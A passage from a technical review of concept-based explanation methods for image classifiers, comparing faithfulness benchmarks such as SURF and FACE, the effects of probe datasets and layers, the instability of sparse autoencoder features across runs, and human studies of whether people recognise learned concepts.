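| Random weights | ICE's test | 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Random weights | SURF | 97.5% | 2.70 | 0.862 |
| All random | ICE's test | 3.3% | 3.17 | 0.882 |
| All random | SURF | 1.3% | 3.17 | 0.883 |

ICE's test doesn't use the explanation's weights, so it gave a perfect score to the explanation with random weights. ConceptSHAP's test did worse, matching the label only 9% of the time for the perfect explanation but, in one version, 97.6% of the time for the completely random one.

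SURF passed, but the check favours it because the perfect explanation has the same form as SURF's surrogate, so SURF was bound to give that explanation a perfect score. The check does establish that a test has to use the weights to detect errors in them.

In the same table, random weights preserved the label for 97.5% of the pictures. They greatly reduced the logits, and the correct class's logit was off by 83% on average, but it had started so far ahead that it usually remained the highest. Whether the label is preserved is therefore evidently a very weak test of an explanation.

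### The right label with the wrong probabilities

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. One of them, CDISCO, finds its directions with a relative of PCA and weights them by gradients. Each method learned its concepts from training pictures, grouped by the label the network gave them, and explained separate test pictures. The rank correlation in the last column compares how the network and the surrogate rank all 101 classes. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

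| Method | Same label | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 |

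Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of these methods is faithful to the network. ICE's explanations led to the right label for 98.9% of the pictures, yet 63% of the probability was on the wrong classes. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO all had slightly higher logit errors than a completely random explanation, whose error was 3.17.

A surrogate can make such errors and still predict the same label as the model. Suppose a network gives a photograph a logit of 8 for "zebra" and 0 for each of the other 100 classes, so the probability of "zebra" is 97%. A surrogate that gives "zebra" 8 and every other class 4 still predicts "zebra", but with a probability of only 35%. The probability error is 0.61 and the logit error is about 4.

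A weighted sum can also have a small logit error and still change many labels. On a second network, VGG11, the SAE had an average logit error of only 0.47 but kept the label for only 62% of the pictures, and its probability error was 0.567. Presumably the network's leading classes were often close together, so small errors could reverse their order. ICE had a much larger logit error on VGG11, 3.58, but kept the label for 93.7% of the pictures. On a third network, InceptionV3, ICE kept it for only 50.3%.

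### Guitar concepts on a rabbit

Kumar and Ahuja trace much of the error to how the methods learn their concepts. All of them except ConceptSHAP and the SAE learn a separate set of concepts for each class, using only pictures of that class. To compute the "guitar" logit of a rabbit picture, SURF has to describe the rabbit with guitar concepts.

Suppose a layer has one channel for wood and one for fur, and the class "guitar" gives them weights of 2 and −3. Guitar pictures contain wood and no fur, so the method finds a single concept, wood, with a weight of 2. A picture of a rabbit on a wooden floor has activations of 1 for wood and 4 for fur. Leaving out the constant, the network computes a "guitar" logit of 2 × 1 − 3 × 4 = −10. The surrogate computes +2 because it includes only the wood and leaves the fur, which makes the network's logit negative, in the residual.

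This would explain why a surrogate's logits can be too high for so many wrong classes. An SAE learns one set of concepts from pictures of all classes, so "fur" is available to every class and can have a negative weight for "guitar". MCD and HU-MCD also learn their concepts class by class, but their subspaces cover more of the activations than single directions do. Kumar and Ahuja add that most of the methods are not designed to reproduce logits.

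### Is the benchmark fair?

ICE and MCD explain a class using its own concepts, so someone who asks why a photograph was labeled "zebra" never sees the guitar concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues' proof that MCD's contributions add up to the logit also applies to one given class at a time. But in SURF's logit error, 100 of the 101 terms come from classes that the network did not choose.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right test of faithfulness depends on what an explanation is meant to account for. SURF is a reasonable test if the explanation is meant to account for the answer "zebra", because the network answers with the class whose logit is highest, so the other logits matter. It is an unfair test if the explanation is meant to account only for the "zebra" logit, since the other logits are then irrelevant.

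Papers on concept explanations often make the second claim, at least implicitly, by saying that they explain a prediction. For the first claim, a fairer test would compare only the logit of the predicted class. Kumar and Ahuja report an error of this kind when they check the measures, but not in the benchmark, so we can't tell from their results how well ICE or MCD does what it was designed to do.

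The choice of test pictures is also a problem, because the same surrogate can score differently on different inputs. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) shows this with a LIME-type local surrogate. Most of the test inputs lay far from the prediction being explained, where the surrogate happened to match the model better, so the average hid the larger error near that prediction, which was the error that mattered. SURF probably has the opposite bias, because it tests each class's concepts mostly on pictures of other classes, where they fit worst.

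Learning concepts from all the classes together could separate the effect of the method from the effect of the pictures it learns from. Vielhaben and colleagues explicitly allow this for MCD. If MCD or ICE then did about as well as the SAE, their worse results would be due to learning from one class at a time. Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark can't show whether this is so, because they gave only the SAE and ConceptSHAP shared concepts.

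The five concepts per class also mean different things for different methods. According to the supplement to Kumar and Ahuja, MCD and HU-MCD used five subspaces and weighted every direction within each subspace separately, so their sums had more than five terms. The SAE had 505 directions, equivalent to five per class, and five were active at a time. It learned from activations before the network averages them over the picture. If the limit of five applied to each position in the grid, a whole picture could involve many more directions.

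CRAFT's poor result may be due more to its weights than to its concepts. SURF multiplies CRAFT's concept scores by its Sobol indices, which Fel and colleagues never proposed as weights in a sum. If the resulting sums are too small, the class probabilities will be nearly equal even when the right class ranks first. This would fit CRAFT's label match of 90.6% and its probability error, which is close to that of the random explanation. The same concepts might have done much better with weights calculated from the last layer.

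The weights the benchmark used for ICE are also unclear. The supplement says only that they came from the TCAV method. That could mean ICE's average slope, which is correct at the last layer, or TCAV's share of positive slopes, which is incorrect there.

I think Kumar and Ahuja are right, however, to leave out the residual. HU-MCD's contributions reconstruct the full logit only if the residual is counted as one of them, though Grobrügge and colleagues present this reconstruction as an advantage of the method. Any set of concepts, even a random one, would be complete in that sense. SURF sets the residual to zero for MCD and HU-MCD, which leaves only the part a reader can interpret.

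Two other tasks partly avoid the problem of the unchosen classes. In the first, a network estimates people's ages from photographs, so there is only one output. The SAE's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The network's own error in estimating age averaged 5.14 years, so even the smaller gap was more than two thirds as large as that error. Kumar and Ahuja ran only these two methods, excluding MCD as incompatible with vision transformers, although Vielhaben and colleagues had used it to explain one.

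The SAE loses its lead to MCD in the second task, where a network decides whether a face has each of a list of attributes. MCD's surrogate agreed with the network on 96.6% of the answers, the SAE's on 81.9% and ICE's on 76.1%. MCD also had the smallest error in the raw outputs, 2.83 compared with 3.16 for the SAE.

### Making concepts faithful while learning them

Bhusal and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence on whether a class's concepts work for its own pictures. They took pictures that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and rebuilt the network's activations from 25 concepts per class. With CRAFT's reconstructions, the network kept the right label for only 40% of train pictures. For English springers, a breed of dog, it kept the label with both ICE and CRAFT, but the probabilities shifted considerably. So at least some of the unfaithfulness doesn't come from applying one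 class's concepts to another class's pictures.

Their method, FACE, tries to prevent this with its extra penalty on the KL divergence. The argument for the penalty rests on Pinsker's inequality, which can be written as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)}$$

where p and q are the probabilities from the real and the rebuilt activations. The left side has the same form as SURF's probability error, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small probability error. A small error in rebuilding the activations gives no such guarantee.

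FACE had the lowest KL divergence on all three collections of pictures that Bhusal and colleagues tried:

| Pictures | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (10 classes) | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| COCO (5 classes) | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| CelebA (4 attributes) | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |

On ImageNet, ICE rebuilt the activations much more accurately than FACE, with a mean squared error of 0.296 compared with 0.497, but its probabilities were further from the model's. FACE kept the right label for every picture in the comparison. It also did best in the deletion tests, scoring 0.891 on ImageNet compared with 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE, although these tests have the faults described above.

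It is less clear that the penalty is responsible. Bhusal and colleagues set its strength, λ, to 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and COCO. In an appendix, they vary λ on ImageNet and find a KL divergence of 0.302 for every value from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. The penalty is effectively switched off at 10⁻²⁵, so at the strength they chose it seems to have no effect on the divergence it is meant to reduce. Stronger penalties increased the divergence, to 0.476 when λ was 1 and 1.744 when λ was 10⁵.

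The size of the penalty also suggests that it has little effect. If the divergence is an average per picture, the penalty adds about three millionths to the total loss. The program stops when the loss changes by less than a thousandth. Bhusal and colleagues nevertheless report that a small penalty clearly improved the deletion and insertion scores.

FACE differs from ordinary NMF in other ways that could account for its lead. It uses a different optimiser and starts from a carefully chosen factorisation, which reportedly improves the explanations. The appendix's 0.302 is also higher than both the 0.220 in the main comparison and CRAFT's 0.240, even though the network and the number of concepts are the same. The pictures may have been different.

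The evidence for the penalty is stronger on CelebA, where λ was 10⁵ and FACE's divergence was about a fifth of CRAFT's, although CelebA has only four classes and so far fewer probabilities to match. The most important concept for "gray hair" was the hair itself in CRAFT, the forehead in ICE and other facial features in FACE. Bhusal and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies on the face. They may be right, since wrinkles and gray hair go together, but low divergence alone doesn't prove it.

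FACE isn't fully faithful either. For a divergence of 0.302, Pinsker's inequality allows a probability error of up to 0.39, and the measured error was 0.27. So about a quarter of the probability was on the wrong classes, for pictures of the concepts' own class. Like ICE's test, this one doesn't involve the weights. FACE ranks its concepts by Sobol indices, so a reader couldn't add up the displayed numbers to get the logit. Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark doesn't include FACE.

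### More concepts

An explanation with as many concepts as the layer has channels could be perfectly faithful, but few people would want to read one that long. Some of the error therefore comes from keeping the explanation short. How quickly the error falls as concepts are added depends on the test.

Zhang and colleagues found that ICE became steadily more faithful on both of their measures as they increased the number of concepts per class used to rebuild activations from 5 to 50. Bhusal and colleagues found that FACE's deletion and insertion scores on ImageNet and COCO rose steeply up to about 25 concepts and hardly at all after that.

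With SURF, adding concepts often didn't help. For ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO, at least one of the two errors barely improved or grew. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved consistently on both errors, though they soon levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many, which qualifies the lead that Grobrügge and colleagues found for HU-MCD in deletion tests.

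Extra concepts may mainly add detail about a class's own pictures, which would explain why ICE improved in one test but not the other. Ten more guitar concepts might distinguish the fretboard from the strings, but they would give the surrogate little information about rabbits.

Kumar and Ahuja recommend choosing the number of concepts at the point where the error levels off. This is better than using 10 or 25 because earlier papers did. But the error curve shows only how many concepts the surrogate can use, and people may be able to use fewer.

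### Only the last step

SURF works only at the network's final layer, where the model itself computes a weighted sum. Even a perfect score would therefore cover only one step of the calculation. It would not show that the concept labeled "fur" responds to fur, or how the earlier layers detected that concept. Kumar and Ahuja leave concepts from earlier layers, such as CRAFT's sub-concepts, to future work.

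Rebuilding the activations and running the rest of the network does work at earlier layers. Researchers often test SAEs this way and report the KL divergence or a similar loss. Kumar and Ahuja object that such numbers, though useful for comparing two SAEs, are hard to interpret on their own, since it isn't obvious whether a divergence of 0.3 is large. One could instead report SURF's probability error, which has a fixed scale from 0 to 1, for the rebuilt activations. But this would again leave the explanation's weights untested, and at an earlier layer the weights don't follow from the directions as they do at the last layer.

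## What changes the explanation when the model stays the same?

An explanation depends on choices outside the model, such as which pictures define a concept, which layer the analyst examines and which random seed the program uses. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of pictures matters. They explained one network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103). Both are part of Broden, which Zhou and colleagues used to split a class's weights.

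Their simplest method doesn't look inside the network. It runs the network on the probe pictures and fits a regression that predicts the network's answer from the concept labels, using as few concepts as it can. These were the leading concepts for three scenes:

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
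| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The dog in the cornfield probably reflects Pascal more than the network. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. According to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's tend to show the whole room.

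NetDissect, a method that names a single channel after the labelled regions it responds to, also gave very different names to 60 of 123 channels depending on the dataset (69 according to the supplement). It named channel 239 "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

In the supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues also try to estimate how much of the network each dataset could explain at best. They retrained the network's last layer from scratch on the probe pictures, using all the activations, to copy the network's original answers. The retrained layer matched only 63.7% of those answers on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. They call this a strict upper bound, which seems too strong, because the original last layer would have matched every answer and Pascal has only about 28 pictures per scene to relearn it from.

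### One word, two directions

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues took 32 concepts that appear in both ADE20k and Pascal and learned a direction for each concept from each dataset. The directions detected their concepts well. When one picture contained the concept and another didn't, the first scored higher 92% of the time on average in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept were usually close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, had a median of 0.078 and a maximum of 0.267, for "ceiling".

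An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a layer has two channels, and a dog in the picture raises the first by 1 without changing the second. In one dataset the pictures also differ in lighting, which moves both channels up or down by the same amount. Subtracting the second channel from the first cancels the lighting, so the direction (1, −1) detects dogs perfectly. In the other dataset the pictures differ in background instead, which raises one channel by as much as it lowers the other. Adding the channels cancels the background, so dogs are detected perfectly by the direction (1, 1), which is at right angles to the first direction.

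If a class gives the channels weights of 1 and 2, a step along (1, −1) changes the logit by 1 − 2 = −1, and a step along (1, 1) changes it by 3. The "dog" concept therefore gets a negative weight with one dataset and a positive weight with the other, while an actual dog raises the logit by 1. Both concept weights correctly describe how the network responds to a direction, but it is a mistake to read either as the network's response to dogs.

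Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such disturbances distractors and propose a different direction, the average activations of pictures with the concept minus the average of those without it. In the example, lighting and background average out, and both datasets give (1, 0). They tested this on pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept, such as photographs of skin with and without an added timestamp, which gave them the true direction. Their directions were closer to it than TCAV's in every convolutional layer of a VGG16 network, but they separated the pictures less well. But if the dogs in a dataset mostly sit on grass, the grass doesn't average out.

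The random pictures that TCAV contrasts with the concept are a smaller source of variation. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of the direction is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random pictures. TCAV's class score can still vary, because it counts only the signs of slopes, and a slope near zero changes sign easily. They therefore analyse averaging over several runs, which reduces the variance further but takes more computing. This makes a direction repeatable for one set of concept pictures, but it wouldn't make explanations based on ADE20k and Pascal agree.

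### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network first detects the toilet and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that toilets should then be easier to learn than bathrooms. To test this, they trained a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the activations of a ResNet18 and measured its average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks pictures that contain the concept above those that don't. Rare concepts and classes score lower on this measure, so the researchers normalised it as if all were equally rare.

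The median score for ease of learning was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was wider for the bird species and attributes that Koh and colleagues used, with medians of 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. The researchers also examined the five leading concepts that Zhou and colleagues' method gives for each of ten random scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from toilet (39.9%) down to screen door (9.6%). For "water park", however, roller coaster, hot tub and playground were all easier to learn than the scene.

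The comparison puts the concepts at some disadvantage. Training adjusted a whole network to the scenes but only a linear classifier to each concept, in some cases with little more than ten positive examples. The activations also came from a network trained on ImageNet rather than on scenes, although Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference when they used activations from a scene network.

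They call learnability a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. I don't think it is strictly necessary, because a network can combine several unreliable detections into a reliable answer. Suppose kitchens contain all of five objects and other rooms contain none of them. If a network detects each object correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, and goes by the majority, it will get the room right 84% of the time. The room is then easier to learn than any of the objects, even though the network uses all five. A network might also detect toilets in a middle layer and merge them into "bathroom" by the last layer, where a linear classifier would no longer find them.

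Low learnability is still a good reason to distrust a concept's name. If a direction barely distinguishes pictures with a screen door from pictures without one, a high score on it is weak evidence of a screen door, regardless of how the network uses that direction.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe pictures that resemble the training data, and only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. They also recommend limiting the number of concepts, based on a study with people that a later section covers. They admit that the first two recommendations are hard to follow because few large datasets have concept labels. Strictly applying the learnability rule would also remove all five concepts for "bathroom".

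### Detecting a concept and using it

Even when a concept is highly learnable, its classifier may be responding largely to whatever tends to accompany the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained a classifier to detect horses in a ResNet50's activations, collected 50 pictures without horses that it wrongly classified as horses, and trained a second classifier with those pictures as its only positive examples. Across 148 concepts, classifiers trained this second way detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two kinds had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, though some of that similarity is built in, because the first classifier's errors determined the second's positive examples.

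A concept direction can also be real without mattering to the prediction. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes and trained a network to find striped triangles. In one version, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. The network detected the striped triangles in all 2,374 test pictures that had them, so it probably wasn't relying on colour. TCAV still gave "red" a high score, because the direction for "red" overlapped with the one for "triangle".

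Correlation can't settle such cases, so some methods intervene. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for the smallest set of concepts that preserves the model's answer when everything else is erased, and the smallest set that changes the answer when erased. This is a more direct test of whether the model uses a concept than a regression on labels. But as with the deletion tests, erasing "red" could also remove part of "triangle". Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest instead generating versions of the picture with and without the concept, which requires a generator that changes nothing else.

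### A different layer

Nicolson and colleagues also compared layers. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although classifiers detected the shapes with over 93% accuracy in both layers. In a ResNet50 trained on ordinary photographs, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

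A concept's measured effect can depend on which layer is tested, because the steps between layers are nonlinear. Moving along the "stripes" direction in an earlier layer shifts the later layer differently for each picture, so in general no single direction in the later layer can have the same effect. Nicolson and colleagues scored the agreement between layers from 0, for an even split over whether a concept helps or hurts, to 1, for full agreement. The average for the ResNet50 was 0.87, but 14% of the combinations of concept and class scored 0.5 or less. They recommend testing several layers, which multiplies the work and may produce contradictory results.

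### Two seeds, two sets of concepts

Discovery methods need no concept labels, but they can explain the same prediction in several ways. Suppose a picture's activations are (2, 1) and the class's weights are 3 and −1, so the logit is 5. With the concept directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 2 and 1 and the contributions are 6 and −1. With (1, 0) and (1, 1), both scores are 1 and the contributions are 3 and 2. Only the first explanation includes a reason against the class, but both sets of contributions add up to exactly the logit, so no test of faithfulness, including SURF, could distinguish between them.

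This is a practical problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same language model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the concepts from the two runs and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The runs shared 42% of about 33,000 concepts for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. On Pythia alone, the overlap fell as the number of concepts grew, but rose with longer training. Across nine runs, about 35% of the concepts in any one run appeared in none of the others.

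A concept can have a clear meaning and still not reappear. One unmatched concept responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't list the features the model truly uses.

Vision models have the same problem. In the tests by Fel, Lubana and colleagues on the vision model DINOv2, the directions from different runs of a TopK SAE had an average similarity of 0.54 after matching. For "rabbit", the second most important concept in one run had no close counterpart in another. Two methods related to NMF each had a similarity of 0.93, but they accounted for only 67% and 55% of the variance in the activations, compared with 90% for the SAE. Their remedy, which builds every direction from averages of real activations, seemed to combine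 the strengths of both, with a similarity of 0.93 and 89% of the variance.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute this. They point out that all runs of the archetypal SAE start from the same directions, the centres that k-means finds, so the runs agree perfectly before training begins. They gave an ordinary SAE the same start, using DINOv2's activations for pictures of rabbits:

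| SAE | Distance between two runs | Share of variance rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

The ordinary SAE was steadier than the archetypal one and rebuilt the activations better. When both kinds started at random on Pythia's activations, the archetypal runs also converged more slowly, ending 0.35 apart compared with 0.17 for the ordinary runs. These tests cover one class of pictures and one layer of one language model, without a search over settings. They are still convincing evidence that a shared start makes an explanation repeatable, as fixing the seed does, without showing that another start would lead to the same concepts.

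How much the instability matters depends on which concepts change. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most concepts reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable concepts damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to rare surface details such as fragments of words. The unstable directions also lay in much the same subspace in every run, even though the individual directions differed. This supports using concepts with several dimensions, like MCD's, because the contribution of a whole subspace can stay the same when its division among single directions changes. These results are averages, though, and an unstable concept could still be important for a particular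 prediction.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new SAE from the concepts that reappeared most often across runs. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, but building it required training several SAEs first.

Explanations can change between runs even when the concept directions are fairly stable, because the concept scores often still vary, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes. It counts an SAE as identifiable only if both the directions and the scores would come out approximately the same given unlimited data. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the variation to the encoder, which computes all the scores in a single pass. Their method solves for the scores of each input separately. Its directions were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six kinds of SAE, and its scores were 35.9% more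 consistent. The drawback is that, like NMF, it needs a separate optimisation for every new input.

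## Do people recognise the learned concepts?

Only studies with people can settle the first of the three claims, that concepts are recognisable. Researchers have mostly used three tasks. In an intruder test, participants see several image pieces, all but one from the same concept, and pick the odd one out. In a matching test, they see a picture with one region highlighted and choose which of several concepts the region belongs to. In a naming test, they describe a concept in a word or two, and the researchers measure how closely the descriptions agree.

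A person could do well on all three tasks without learning anything about the model, because none of them involves a concept weight or a predicted class. For example, a person can see that five patches of striped fur belong together whether stripes add 5 to the "zebra" logit or nothing.

### Spotting the intruder

Ghorbani and colleagues had about 30 people pick the image that didn't belong from sets of six. Fifteen questions used concepts that ACE had found in an Inception network, and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Participants were right 99% of the time on ACE's concepts and 97% of the time on the hand-labelled ones, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

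The gap is only a third of a question per person, and the test was too easy to show whether ACE's concepts or human ones are more coherent. ACE also discards outlying segments, so participants never saw the most doubtful examples.

In a second experiment, 30 people saw four segments from one ACE concept next to four random segments from the same class, and chose the set they found more meaningful. They chose the ACE segments 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". So people can agree that segments belong together but disagree about what they show. This matters in a local linear explanation because someone who reads a large contribution as "person" would draw a different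 conclusion about the model than someone who reads it as "face".

CRAFT finds sub-concepts by splitting a concept at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues used a harder version of the intruder test to check whether these sub-concepts are clearer than the concepts they come from. Participants saw five crops, and the intruder came from a different concept of the same class. The volunteers were 36 machine learning experts and 37 people with no special knowledge of computer vision.

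| Intruder test | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |

These scores are far above the 20% expected from guessing but far below ACE's 99%. The gain from splitting was statistically significant only for the laypeople, and barely so (p = 0.043).

Participants also saw single crops and chose whether each fitted better with its sub-concept or with the parent concept. Both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This is limited evidence that the sub-concepts are meaningful, because a sub-concept contains a narrower range of crops than its parent, so its crops tend to look more alike even when the split is pointless. For example, if someone split pictures of dogs' heads by background brightness, a crop with a dark background would probably seem to fit better with the other dark ones.

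### Matching a region to a concept

Zhang and colleagues objected to demonstrating interpretability with a few well-chosen examples and wanted a test that could fail. They designed an experiment to compare NMF, clustering and PCA as ways of finding concepts within ICE. They ran it on a ResNet50 and an Inception-V3 trained on ImageNet, and on a ResNet50 trained on bird species. They randomly assigned 157 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk to nine groups, one for each combination of method and model, with about 17 people per group.

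Each participant saw five practice pictures and 15 test pictures, all from different, randomly chosen classes. ICE had learned ten concepts for each class, and the five with the highest weights were the candidates. Each picture had one concept highlighted and appeared next to five rows of example pictures, one row per candidate. Participants chose the row that matched the highlighted concept and described each candidate in one or two words. Zhang and colleagues converted the descriptions into word vectors and computed the average cosine similarity between participants, which is higher when people use words with related meanings. At the end, participants filled in a questionnaire on how satisfied they were with the explanations.

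| Setting | Method | Correct matches | Similarity of names | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | NMF | 74.4% | 0.59 | 77.7% |
| | Clustering | 66.3% | 0.56 | 75.6% |
| | PCA | 37.8% | 0.52 | 78.3% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | NMF | 62.6% | 0.57 | 69.3% |
| | Clustering | 44.8% | 0.53 | 75.1% |
| | PCA | 40.0% | 0.49 | 76.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | NMF | 81.1% | 0.70 | 79.5% |
| | Clustering | 78.6% | 0.70 | 75.0% |
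| | PCA | 57.0% | 0.59 | 61.1% |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001). It clearly beat clustering only on Inception-V3 (p = 0.019), and the two performed about equally on the birds. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim only that NMF's concepts are at least as interpretable as clustering's. The names differed significantly between methods only for the birds.

PCA's scores are even closer to chance than they appear, because Zhang and colleagues excluded everyone who got less than 20% right, the rate expected from guessing. Someone who guesses on all 15 questions has about a 40% chance of scoring below 20%, and the guessers who remain average 27%. For PCA's 37.8%, 27% is therefore a better baseline than 20%.

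PCA's poor result makes sense because it finds directions such as "more mouth and less eyes than average", which have no everyday name. Five pictures that score high on such a direction may share little that a person would notice.

### Confident without being right

People's confidence hardly tracked their accuracy. With the first network, the group that saw PCA's concepts matched barely half as many regions as the group that saw NMF's, yet was slightly more confident. On Inception-V3, the NMF group had the highest accuracy and the lowest confidence, although the differences in confidence could be due to chance. People's ratings of how well they understood the explanations also hardly tracked accuracy. On ImageNet with ResNet50, these ratings averaged 4.3 for NMF, 4.2 for clustering and 4.0 for PCA, and they did not differ significantly in any setting.

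The birds were the only case where people had some sense that PCA was failing them. Their confidence with PCA dropped to 61.1%, significantly below the 79.5% with NMF, and they were less satisfied with PCA (3.0) than with clustering (4.1).

With 17 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences in the ratings. But it clearly detected the differences in accuracy, so the gap between felt and measured understanding is probably real. One likely cause is that each participant saw only one method and had no clearer concepts to compare it with. Another may be that all the pictures in a question came from one class, so a person could mistake whatever five photographs of dogs have in common for the concept.

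Ratings alone are therefore poor evidence that people recognise a concept. This limits part of a more recent study, *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), in which participants rated sets of concepts for ten classes on a ten-point scale. The averages were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts corresponded to the class. Nobody rated another method's concepts, so we can't tell whether PCA's would have scored as highly.

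### Recognisable but hard to tell apart

Grobrügge and colleagues adapted the matching test to compare HU-MCD with MCD and ACE, using ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet50. The 41 participants each answered 15 questions, five per method. They could choose up to three of the five candidates, or none. They also marked which candidates they recognised and described those in one or two words.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
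|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Same, counting only those with a unique description | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of names for the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of names for different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

MCD's results show why it helps to use more than one task. People said they recognised half of its concepts, more than for ACE, but matched fewer than a third of the regions. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute this to MCD's concepts looking very similar within a class. The names people gave support this, since names for two different MCD concepts were almost as similar as names for the same concept (0.38 compared with 0.41). If three terms in an explanation all look like "fur", a reader can recognise each one without knowing how they differ.

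The same reasoning probably explains why ACE scored 99% in its own intruder test but 43% here. An intruder test requires only that a concept's members resemble one another, while a matching test also requires the concept to differ from the four other concepts shown with it. ACE cuts every picture at three scales, so it can produce one concept for a wheel and another for the wheel with part of the van, and a participant may reasonably hesitate between them. The studies also used different networks and classes.

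Elisha and colleagues repeated this design with 58 participants to test their own method, ConEx. Like LAD, ConEx starts from names. A language model lists attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model is used to find them in the pictures. ConEx discards attributes that appear in fewer than 15% of the class's pictures. It then computes a direction for each remaining attribute from a difference of averages, much as Pahde and colleagues do.

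| | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 72.1% | 58.5% | 34.3% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 70.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% |
| Similarity of names for the same concept | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of names for different concepts | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The ConEx study shows the same pattern for MCD as before, but more strongly. However, some of its statistics are hard to reconcile with its design. ACE's lead over MCD in matching is 24 percentage points, twice the lead in the study by Grobrügge and colleagues, and the ConEx study had more participants. Yet the two p-values are almost identical, 0.028 and 0.029. A 24-point gap among 58 people should normally give a much smaller p-value. Until someone explains this, the ConEx study deserves less weight than its size suggests.

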